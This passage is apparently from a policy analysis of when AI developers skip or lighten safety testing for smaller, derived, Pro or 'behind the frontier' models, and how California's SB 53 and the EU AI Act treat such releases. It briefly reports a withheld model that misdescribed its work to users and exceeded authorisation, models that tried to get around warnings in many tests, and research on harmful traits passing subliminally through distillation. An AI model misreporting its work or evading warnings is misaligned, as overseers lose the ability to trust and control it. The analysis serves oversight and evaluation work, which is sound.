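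A general index can also rise while a particular danger stays about the same. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and found it broadly similar to o3 in biology. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on a virology test and 53.7% on a test about human pathogens, while o3 scored 42.0% and 58.3%. But Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 was better than o3 at hacking. A developer would therefore do better to apply its trigger separately to each dangerous domain.

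The earlier model used for comparison needs to stay fixed too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that changes to OpenAI's tests make many scores in older cards unsuitable for direct comparison. If the earlier model has improved since its assessment, comparing the new release with the current version will understate the release's advance over the version that was assessed. To avoid this, a developer has to keep the exact version it assessed and run the same tests on both models.

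### The inheritance argument

Developers make a slightly different argument for smaller and derived models, which they often release alongside a larger one (the "parent"). Google, for instance, relied on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro for the less capable Gemini 3 Flash. The argument needs three premises:

1. The developer tested the parent well, and judged its risk acceptable.
2. The variant is no more capable than the parent in any of the tested domains.
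3. The variant has the same safeguards, and people can use it under the same conditions.

If these premises are all true, the variant should add little risk beyond what the developer has already accepted. The argument is good and probably works for many cheap models. But any one of the premises can be false even when the others are true, regardless of when the law counts a modified model as new.

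The assessment of an earlier or larger model can miss an ability because the developer ran the test too few times. In its original tests of ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI set it a simulated attack that required gaining higher privileges in a small network. The model failed all 16 attempts. OpenAI later ran 30 attempts, and the model succeeded once. If its true success rate is 1 in 30, it would fail all 16 attempts about 58% of the time, or (29/30)¹⁶, even though it can sometimes do the task.

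One success in 30 at an easy exercise doesn't make a model dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that its results are a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools, prompts or further training could reveal more. A developer that applies the original model's results to a variant will also overlook any abilities those tests missed.

**Is the variant really no more capable?** Specialised training is the clearest way for this premise to fail, because it can make a model much better in one field while leaving it the same or worse in others. Even excellent tests of the general-purpose parent could miss what the variant had learned. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, has its own section of dangerous capability evaluations. These include the usual tests on virology and laboratory troubleshooting, and much more specialised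 ones, such as predicting how a protein will function or whether a coronavirus can enter cells. The section also covers cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

**Are the safeguards and conditions the same?** The assessment of the earlier or larger model may depend heavily on its refusals. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5, the release version refused every long or agentic task. A version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse did substantially better overall than experienced people, though not at automating laboratory equipment. If a developer made a smaller model with the same biological ability and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone could train away the refusals. No company would be monitoring the requests either, so the smaller model would pose a greater risk.

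Price is also a condition of use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, a million input tokens cost $10 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fast and cheap model. If an attack needs many attempts, someone can make a hundred times as many with Luna for the same money, assuming the attempts are equally long. Luna would need to be much worse at each attempt to offset this advantage.

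OpenAI's current approach takes some of this into account. In its November 2026 post on safety reviews, OpenAI wrote that it considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". In September, it had also added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that gave people a new way to use the existing Astra model.

Showing that a variant is no more capable than its parent gives little reassurance if the parent is itself dangerous. OpenAI's footnote on derived models accounts for this by applying only where the parent stayed below High. GPT-5.6 shows why the condition is necessary. It was released as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High for both cyberattacks and biology, and adapted the safeguards to each. Inferring low risk from low price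 or small size would therefore have been wrong for Terra and Luna.

### Smaller models

The GPT-5 card describes a smaller model doing better than a larger one in a dangerous domain. OpenAI tested several models in a "cyber range", a simulated network where the model must plan and carry out an attack from start to finish, with five scenarios and 30 attempts at each. Without hints, GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of the scenarios, while its smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, solved one of them twice.

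The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. But when OpenAI gave the models a rough plan, the smaller one solved that scenario consistently and two others occasionally. It was also the first OpenAI model to solve the most difficult scenario, an attack on an online shop. OpenAI thought this was probably because the models built their solutions differently, with the larger one usually stopping sooner.

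OpenAI still considered the smaller model well short of a significant cyber risk, and the smaller model did no better than the larger one on a separate set of hacking challenges. The result therefore leaves OpenAI's final verdict intact, but it undermines the idea that a developer can test only the largest model and assume the others are weaker. Readers of the card know about this exception only because OpenAI tested the smaller model too.

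The two models differed much more in what they knew. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without using the web, the mini version 22%, and the even smaller nano version 11%. Yet the full and mini versions were the two best models OpenAI had tested at fixing real code. Shrinking a model apparently reduces its factual knowledge more than its skills, so a smaller model should be a poor source of obscure biological knowledge but not necessarily bad at hacking. Tools can make up for some of the missing facts. ChatGPT agent with web browsing scored highest on one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

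### What survives distillation

OpenAI doesn't say in its card whether it made the smaller GPT-5 models by distillation, but published research on distillation shows a similar pattern. For its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, then gave them the same tests as R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) |
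|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability in both subjects, at less than a twentieth of its size. The smallest model matters more for the inheritance argument because it scored about three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics but far lower in science, where guessing alone would score 25%. Ranking these two models by a single measure would therefore be badly wrong about one of the subjects.

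DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone, without examples from R1, and it reached only 47.0% on the mathematics test. Distillation can therefore give a small model abilities that would be much harder to train into it directly. A developer that judges a small model by its size or training compute will underestimate the abilities it gained through distillation.

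Distillation doesn't copy everything, however. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. The models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. This is consistent with DeepSeek's results if the abilities that transfer depend largely on the training examples, because DeepSeek's examples were mostly worked reasoning.

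A developer can take advantage of this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained new models on the outputs of models that had been trained to suppress particular abilities. The new models learned the wanted abilities, and the suppressed ones were much harder to restore than in the originals. A distilled model could in this way be safer than its parent, even if its weights are released.

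But a developer who reads the training examples may still miss traits that they pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect occurred when the two models started from the same base model, as a developer's own variants often do. The researchers found that harmful tendencies could also spread this way.

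These studies mostly measured mathematics, general knowledge and harmless preferences, so they are indirect evidence about biological weapons or hacking. They suggest that a developer can expect a distilled model to be weaker on average, but should still run its screening tests on the distilled model itself, especially tests of skills that depend more on reasoning than on memory.

### "Pro" models

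The premise that a new release is no more capable than the assessed model is usually false for a Pro model, which is designed to use extra computation to produce better answers that customers will pay for. GPT-5 Pro, for example, works on a problem several times in parallel.

If a model succeeds once in 15 attempts, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did in the simulated network, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − (14/15)¹², or about 56%. Repeated attempts help most when it is obvious which one succeeded. Hackers can often see whether an attack worked, but someone who receives twelve laboratory biology protocols may have no quick way to tell which one works.

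OpenAI relied on the ordinary model's results for only part of its assessment of GPT-5 Pro. It considered the results on disallowed content and similar tests "strong proxies" and did not repeat those tests. In biology, it also tested the Pro version directly, because the ordinary model was already near the High threshold and the extra computation could improve some scores. It treated both models as High in any case. It seems right to me that a developer should rely less on a parent model's results the closer that model is to a threshold.

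OpenAI published no system card for GPT-5.4 Pro. The card that accompanied its release covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Pro was OpenAI's strongest model at the time on Epoch's index, 1.7 points above GPT-5.4, so the company could hardly have called it behind the frontier. OpenAI may have tested Pro, but outsiders had no results from any such tests.

OpenAI's partial tests of GPT-5.5 Pro gave that model better coverage. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT runs on GPT-6 Astra. The Astra card is therefore relevant to GPT-6 Pro, provided that OpenAI tested Astra with as much computation as Pro users get.

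The ordinary models may also be getting worse as proxies. On Epoch's index, the Pro version outscored the ordinary one by 0.5 points for GPT-5, 0.9 for GPT-5.2, 1.7 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.5. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the index doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. But a developer that accepted the proxy in 2025 because the gap was small would have had good reason to check the gap again a year later.

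OpenAI avoided much of this problem in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 by running ordinary safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest. If the highest setting tested is also the highest on sale, the developer doesn't need to guess how much a Pro version adds.

### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reported. Sol had three obvious reference models, and each would have supported a different conclusion.

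GPT-6.1 Sol appears to be a larger update to GPT-6 Sol than the ".1" in its name implies. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reported that the new model more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of scientific work and gained 7 percentage points on a test of computer use. Given those figures, OpenAI could not have safely assumed that the assessment of GPT-6 Sol still applied.

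GPT-6 Astra, the larger model already on sale, was a closer match to GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol equalled it on one coding benchmark and came within 2.1 points of it on computer use, at about a fifth of the price per token. Astra's assessment is therefore a more reasonable guide to what Sol can do. But OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, so relying on that assessment would be a reason to give Sol strong safeguards, not to exempt it.

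Models related to the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra might share its faults as well as its abilities. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that besides its problems with authorisation, the model fell short in how it described its work to users. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task becomes difficult. If OpenAI trained Sol with similar methods, it might have struck a similar balance.

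OpenAI tested Sol's behaviour directly, and the results were mixed but better than its predecessor's:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Digital Trends published these figures, which come from OpenAI. They are good evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra's faults did not simply carry over to Sol, but a model that tries to get around a warning in nearly a quarter of difficult tests still needs monitoring. The figures don't measure biological or cyber capability.

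OpenAI has continued to document its smaller models, though not always in the same way. It covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, then published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for their October update. Later that month, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra.

For the next generation, OpenAI gave the larger and smaller models separate ratings. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both reached Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, but that only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement. If OpenAI had assumed that Sol, the smaller model, was one risk level lower in every category, it would have been right about self-improvement but wrong about cyberattacks and biology.

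## Is a model exempt because others already offer the same capability?

Someone planning an attack can choose among many models and tools. A developer may therefore argue that a new model adds no risk if people can already get its dangerous capabilities elsewhere. On this view, the risk of a release depends on its marginal capability, meaning what it lets people do that they couldn't already do.

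Exempting a model because others already offer the same capability is sound in principle, since a release can only be blamed for harm that would not have happened without it. But it depends on what counts as "already available" and on someone having measured both the new model and the alternatives.

### Available from whom?

A developer can compare a release with its own earlier models, with competitors' models, or with whatever anyone can download or look up. It knows the most about its own models, and can run the same tests on the new model and the earlier one and monitor them in the same way. Comparing a release with the developer's own earlier models is close to the inheritance argument within one model family, and it has the same weaknesses.

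Competitors' closed models, which people can use only through the company's service, are harder to use as a baseline. A developer can buy access to a rival's model but usually can't test a version without refusals or see how the rival monitors its users. The rival can also tighten its filters or withdraw the model, making the capability unavailable.

Adding another closed model can also increase risk, even if it is no more capable than the others and its safeguards are just as strong. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and each company's safeguards stop an attacker 90% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who tries all three gets help about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A fourth such model raises this to 34%. If all the safeguards fail on the same requests, the fourth model adds no risk. The actual increase is probably somewhere between these two cases.

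The argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw the copies or make people keep the safeguards. An attacker who has an equally capable open-weight model gains little from another model. But equally capable models can still differ in how easy they are to run and use. A very large model needs expensive hardware or a hosting service, and a free chatbot is much easier for a novice to use.

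A model can give someone more help with a dangerous procedure than the internet does, even if most of the facts are public, because it can collect those facts, adapt them to the person's equipment and explain what went wrong. A developer that uses the internet as its baseline therefore needs to compare what people achieve with the model and with a search engine, not just check whether each fact is online.

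### What the frameworks allow

In section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allows for the possibility that another frontier developer will release a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
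- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This clause doesn't waive any tests. OpenAI could hardly use it without testing, because it would need to know which threshold its model had reached before deciding which safeguards to relax.

Section 4.2 also lets OpenAI take competitors into account, but without requiring a public acknowledgement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a competitor's release without anyone outside the company finding out.

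This argument is harder to make under OpenAI's thresholds. The High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a competitor's recent release of a similar model doesn't exempt a new one. The High threshold for AI self-improvement likewise uses researchers' productivity in 2024. The High threshold for cyberattacks has no date. It refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", which could be read as excluding bottlenecks that other models have already removed, but OpenAI's own examples don't depend on what competitors offer.

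OpenAI says its criteria for which dangers to track were influenced by Meta's framework. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools and without frontier AI, including at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost.

Meta gave marginal capability a larger role in its 2025 framework. A model reached the most severe risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, if two models enabled the same attack, neither would reach that level.

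The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a more careful version of this idea. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model has usually been through a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also not foresee new ways for the new model to cause harm, or know of other differences that would increase the risk.

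A developer that meets this test can skip some of the more demanding work, such as independent evaluation, but it still has to run the benchmarks. The test covers safeguards as well as capabilities. A competitor's closed model would rarely qualify as the reference, because outsiders seldom know enough about it.

### Reflection's comparison for Beam

The AI company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026 and assessed it by its marginal risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that it doesn't materially expand these threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection tested Beam extensively before reaching this rating, and didn't use the comparison as a reason to skip the tests.

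For biology, Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models and ran each automated test three times. The expert scores below come from the tests' developers and are only a rough guide, because the experts often answered different subsets of the questions.

| Test | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Beam's rank | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th | 33% |
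| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Virology laboratory work | 52% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 61% | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Designing DNA fragments for assembly | 82.1% | 100% | 11th | – |
| Getting DNA sequences past safety screening (simulated) | 27.9% | 46.2% | 11th | – |

Beam ranked first on the pathogen test, but the order of the top five models could easily be chance, because the test has only 100 questions and one percentage point separated them. Beam's rank still ranged from first to eleventh across the tests. If Reflection had used only the molecular biology test and found Beam in eighth place, it would have had no reason to expect a leading score on pathogens.

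Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and an expert scored the plans. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3. However, nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

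Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, partly because nobody worked without a model, which leaves no baseline for either group. Even if a model substantially helped one novice in ten, a group of ten would include no such person about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Reflection also doesn't adequately explain one Kimi user's score of 56. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns people with a basic technical background, who might do considerably better than Reflection's participants.

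The benchmarks are better evidence for Reflection's narrower claim, that Beam adds little to what people can already download. Reflection tested all the models itself with similar settings, and it compared an open release with other open releases, whose safeguards users can also remove. When a comparison is this well measured, people would probably learn little from repeating every expensive study for each similar model. A developer could reasonably spend the money on a larger trial of the strongest open-weight model, then use cheaper tests to check whether its own model is weaker.

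### When everyone cites everyone else

Comparing models with each other can't show how much risk they have added together. Reflection reports that all 13 models beat the experts' reference score in the table on the pathogen test, with the weakest scoring 48.3%. Each developer could compare its model with the other twelve, find nothing unusual and call the added risk limited. Each might be right about its own release, even if the thirteen together had made dangerous knowledge far easier to get than it was in 2021.

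The baseline also rises over time. If five companies release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, each company has to justify only its own small increase. A single company can avoid this by comparing every release with its last fully assessed model. Across an industry, nobody is responsible for choosing the model to compare against, and a careful company may end up comparing its release with a careless competitor's model.

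Something like this has already happened with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Reflection used it as one of the comparison models for Beam. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Z.ai had reported no results on benchmarks of cyber capability or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. Government evaluators and others later supplied much of the missing information, but people had already downloaded the model by then.

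A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's 2021 tools prevents this drift, but it can lead to strict safeguards on a model whose capability is already freely available and can't be withdrawn. Those safeguards may inconvenience biologists without stopping any attackers. It is better to measure capability against the fixed baseline and consider competitors only when choosing safeguards. Section 4.3 mostly follows this approach, and it requires the company to tell the public when a competitor's conduct has changed the company's own.

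### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

Two equally capable models pose different risks if one refuses a dangerous request and the other carries it out. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks.

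GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI gave it that had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software vulnerabilities and didn't mention a malicious purpose. An attacker can therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested.

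CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because anyone running their own copy can remove its refusals altogether. A closed model is therefore a much weaker reason to exempt an open release than an open-weight model is to exempt a closed one. Even if GLM-5.2 were exactly as capable as a monitored competitor, its release would give attackers the same ability without the monitoring.

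"A few months behind" can also describe a large difference in ability. CAISI published these scores, for which it switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits for known flaws in a browser component) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

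GLM-5.2 scored only a little over half as much as GPT-5.5 on both tests, so Z.ai could not have argued from these results that GLM-5.2 added no risk because GPT-5.5 already offered the same capability. But the results also don't show that GLM-5.2 was safe, because they don't establish how much hacking ability is enough to cause severe harm.

### A gap of four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which concludes that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

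In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

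AISI also tested the models on long simulated attacks. One of these, on a company network of about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek's gap on this test was longer than the headline range.

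Other evaluators found a similar pattern. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model and reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it performed better on self-contained technical tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research on real targets. Even where the model failed, it often got partway, for example by gaining access to an internal network.

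AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence for its estimate because it has only a few of them and the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the intruder. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill. AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimate covers only hacking, and AISI doesn't claim that future open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

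The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. A developer that compares only success rates would miss this difference.

### Behind the frontier but past the threshold

A delay of several months helps defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But the delay doesn't make the later model less dangerous than the earlier one was. A model that is "behind the frontier" trails its competitors, but it can still reach a danger threshold, because the threshold is defined by what the model can do.

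If the best existing model in some dangerous domain has not passed the danger threshold, any less capable release is below the threshold too. OpenAI's models were still in this position when it released GPT-4.1. Once the best model passes the threshold, a less capable release can still be dangerous, and the range of capability for which this is true widens as the best model improves.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and began releasing it in September 2026. If AISI's gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI had replaced Astra with a stronger version by November, so the open-weight developer could truthfully say its model was well behind the frontier. The threshold would be the same, but the developer would have no way to monitor users or withdraw the model. Astra may prove harder to match than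 the models AISI studied, in which case the same problem would arise later.

A rule could avoid this by comparing models with the frontier only to decide which to test first. Once any model crossed a threshold, every later release with a plausible chance of reaching the same level would need testing, even if it was behind the frontier. OpenAI's general scope rule comes close to this, but the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

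Z.ai was more cautious with its next model than a strict reading of such a definition would require. On 14 August 2026 it said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published two cyber benchmark scores and used the delay to evaluate the model's safety with vetted security partners.

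A two-week delay leaves little time to fix problems in a model that nobody can recall once it is released. DeepLearning.AI contrasts this temporary precaution with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Still, Z.ai based the delay on what GLM-5.3 could do, even though US companies had stronger models.

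## Do the laws leave the decision to the developer?

California and the European Union have turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but both mostly let the developer decide, at least at first, whether a release falls under them. The EU then requires the developer of a model above a certain size to notify the European Commission, which can overrule the developer. In California, a developer that considers a release exempt doesn't have to tell anyone, and only the Attorney General can sue it for the penalties in the law.

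### Which models California covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learned from a broad set of data and can adapt to many different tasks.

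This definition doesn't depend on capability. A model above the limit is a frontier model even if stronger ones exist, so its developer couldn't escape the law by arguing that it is "not a frontier model" in OpenAI's sense. The law also doesn't cover models below the limit, however dangerous they are. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether that model would have exceeded the limit. A model trained only on genetic sequences would probably not be covered at any size, because it isn't general enough to be a foundation model.

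California's legislators knew the limit would miss some risks. They wrote in the act that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and summarise their risk assessments. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The section on penalties mentions only large developers.

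### When California requires a report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

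If this rule had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and the model had been above the limit, Google would have broken it by publishing the dangerous capability results 34 days after launch. Google might have argued that an "experimental" release isn't a deployment, because the act excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". That exception fits a handful of outside testers much better than a release open to all of Google's free users, but no court has yet decided what "primary purpose" means.

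The act doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report. The company therefore sets its own threshold for updates, and the law requires it to follow that threshold. A developer that promised a report after every fourfold increase in effective compute would have to keep that promise, but it would have much more freedom if it had promised one after every "meaningful" change.

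California doesn't prescribe any particular tests either. The report has to summarise the assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so if the framework calls only for screening tests, a summary of those is enough. The law is strongest against a developer that tests a covered model and withholds the results. It also makes it hard to skip testing altogether, since the framework has to explain how the developer assesses whether its models reach dangerous thresholds, but it does much less to prevent light testing.

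The act is stricter than most of the frameworks about the argument that others already offer the same capability. It excludes a risk if the information behind it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a textbook or a website but not a rival's chatbot.

### Who can overrule a developer in California

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

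This helps less against a doubtful exemption than it appears to. A company would take a serious legal risk if it claimed that a model was below the limit when it knew otherwise. But the ban concerns statements about *frontier* models. A company that released a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and called it harmless could argue that the ban didn't apply to that model.

The act doesn't require developers to record why they treated a model as exempt, or to notify the state. But a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This helps prevent the kind of silent revisions that Zhu counted, although the justification doesn't have to list every change.

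Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but the office has no power to decide that an exempt model should have been covered. Employees may be the best check. The act protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has violated it and report this to the Attorney General. Such an employee might know the computation figure or be able to find it, while an outsider would usually have to guess.

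The definitions can change, but slowly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update them. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists its criteria, which include whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but amendments replaced this with recommendations to the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A new kind of dangerous model could therefore be on sale for a year or more before the definition covers it.

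### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and cover only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unlike California's definition, this presumption can be rebutted, and the Act can also cover models below the threshold.

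When a model passes the limit, or the developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It can argue at the same time that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays under the rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as presenting systemic risk, based on criteria such as its size, abilities and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer must wait at least six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment.

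| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Who decides first | The developer | The developer |
| Exemption for a model above the limit | None | Only if the developer persuades the Commission |
| Notice for a model below the limit | None | None |
| Who can overturn the decision | The Attorney General, by suing | The Commission, directly |
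| Can a regulator add a model below the limit? | No | Yes |

The EU's procedure is the stronger of the two for a model above the limit, because the developer has to make its case for an exemption to someone who can refuse it. Below the limit, the difference is smaller in practice, because the Commission can act only on models it knows enough about, and a developer has no duty to tell it about a small model that is good at hacking.

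A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can meet the Act's requirements. A developer that signs it prepares a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary, and in some cases not even that. The AI Office could therefore have a full report on a model released without a public system card. California requires a shorter report, but it must be public from the first day of release.

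The Code allows lighter tests between full assessments, at set points such as after a given amount of time or additional training. It also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Here too, the developer makes the first judgment but must be able to justify it to the AI Office.

### What counts towards the limit

Whether a model exceeds a limit can depend on which stages of its training count. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and later another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Neither stage alone reaches California's limit, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, 10% above it.

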